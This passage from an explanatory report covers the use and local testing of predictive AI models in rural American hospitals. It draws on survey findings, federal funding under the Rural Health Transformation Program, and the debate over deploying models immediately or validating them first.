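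Other foundation models learn from real health records, often by predicting the next diagnosis, test or prescription in a patient's history. A hospital can then train a small final model on its own patients. This could require fewer labelled patients, but the large model may also have learned practices specific to the hospitals that supplied its records, as the pathology models did. A convincing test for rural use would exclude rural hospitals from the pretraining data, use the same few hundred local patients to adapt the foundation model and fit a simple regression, and compare both calibration and AUC.

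### Which hospitals test their models?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which American hospitals reported whether they used predictive models linked to their health records, and how many of those models had been tested for accuracy on local data.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive models | Of those, tested all or most models |
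|---|---|---|
| Urban | 81% | 75% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% |

About 61% of urban hospitals, 34% of rural hospitals and 15% of independent hospitals both used predictive models and had tested most of them (calculated by multiplying the columns). The rural–urban gap in testing grew from 8 percentage points in 2023 to 15 in 2024, because testing became much more common in urban hospitals but only slightly more common in rural ones.

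Even these figures may overstate how much rural hospitals know. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its network had tested the model mainly on urban patients. In Tennessee, such a test would have hidden the rural results almost completely. The question also gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, so a hospital could answer yes without checking calibration.

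Being rural may matter less than being small and independent. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used predictive AI. After adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics, hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use it than independent ones, and hospitals with Epic's software were 21 points more likely than those with another vendor's. Rural and urban hospitals did not differ significantly, but critical access hospitals, a federal category of small and mostly remote hospitals, were still 8 points less likely to use it.

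Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, used the same survey and also found that belonging to a system was consistently associated with greater use. Most of their adjusted rural–urban differences were not significant, though rural hospitals were 7 percentage points less likely to use predictive models that don't involve machine learning. Both studies measured whether hospitals used models, not whether they tested them. Adjustment also does not remove the gap for patients, who go without a model even if their rural hospital lacks one because it is small.

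Researchers suggest that hospitals may not test AI tools for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). A large system can spread the cost of testing across its hospitals. Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, is rural, but data scientists at its parent system help check AI tools before and after they go into use, according to Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026).

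### Deploy now or test first?

Federal money is now speeding up adoption. The Rural Health Transformation Program will give states $50 billion over five years (KFF, *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program*, 2026). States are spending some of it on AI. In Alaska, more than 200 organisations applied for shares of $272 million, and a lawmaker said the programme's design "is almost directing us to AI" (GovTech, *Do Alaska Rural Health Transformation Funds Point to AI?*, 2026). By November 2026, federal officials had delayed the second year's awards (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America's Health*, 2026), so the money may arrive unevenly.

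Supporters of rapid deployment argue that rural patients often have no specialist to compare a model with. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, quote the US health secretary's prediction that AI nurses will provide "concierge care" to rural patients, and a technology manager at a Nebraska hospital who says AI already saves clinicians time. The American Hospital Association (2026) presents Sanford Health, a large rural system, as a successful example of combining predictive analytics with virtual care. Many of these tools are chatbots or note-taking programs, not clinical prediction models, so their benefits are weak evidence for importing a risk score.

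A stronger argument is that even a mediocre model can help staff decide how to use their limited time. Suppose a rural hospital discharges 500 patients, 60 of whom will be readmitted within a month, and a nurse has time to telephone 50. Choosing patients at random would reach about 6 of the 60. Choosing them with a model would reach about 11 if its AUC were 0.63, and about 8 if it were 0.56. Neither model has to be calibrated for this, and waiting ten years to collect enough records before using one would not help patients or staff.

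But suppose the hospital used the same models to cancel follow-up appointments for the half of patients with the lowest predicted risk. That half would include about 20 of the 60 future readmissions with the better model and 26 with the worse one. Missing those patients could be more dangerous in a district where the next hospital is two hours away than in a city. False alarms can also do more harm there if they take up the only nurse on duty or lead to an unnecessary transfer.

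Others therefore want models tested first. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that a model must be evaluated in the setting where it will be used, and cites the first Epic sepsis model as a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that Kansas require "rural proofing", a check of how a policy or tool would work in rural conditions, before state agencies adopt high-impact AI. Brian Whitacre, an economist quoted by Oklahoma State University, complains that the federal programme promotes AI without guidelines for evaluating it. Zionts and Tahir also mention several reports that found little evidence that AI improves rural patients' health or access to care.

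How long a hospital should wait before using a model depends on the harm a wrong prediction could cause. It could immediately start using a model that only adds telephone calls, while staff record the predictions and outcomes. If a model will be used to decide who can go without a test, a transfer or an appointment, the hospital should first run it without showing doctors the predictions, until there are enough events to check it.

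Small hospitals could do much of this together. Twenty rural hospitals with 1,000 discharges each would collect 20,000 records in a year, more than any of the Tennessee hospitals needed, and no large city hospital would dominate the data. They would still have to report results for each hospital separately, because performance can differ between rural hospitals. The AUC was 0.68 at one of the two in Tennessee and 0.56 at the other. Richwine and colleagues think the federal programme could help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI, and Chen and Yan suggest evaluating shared technical staff and infrastructure. But hospitals in one state may not learn what happened in another, because states must send progress reports to the federal government but, according to Zionts (2026) in *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say*, do not have to publish them.
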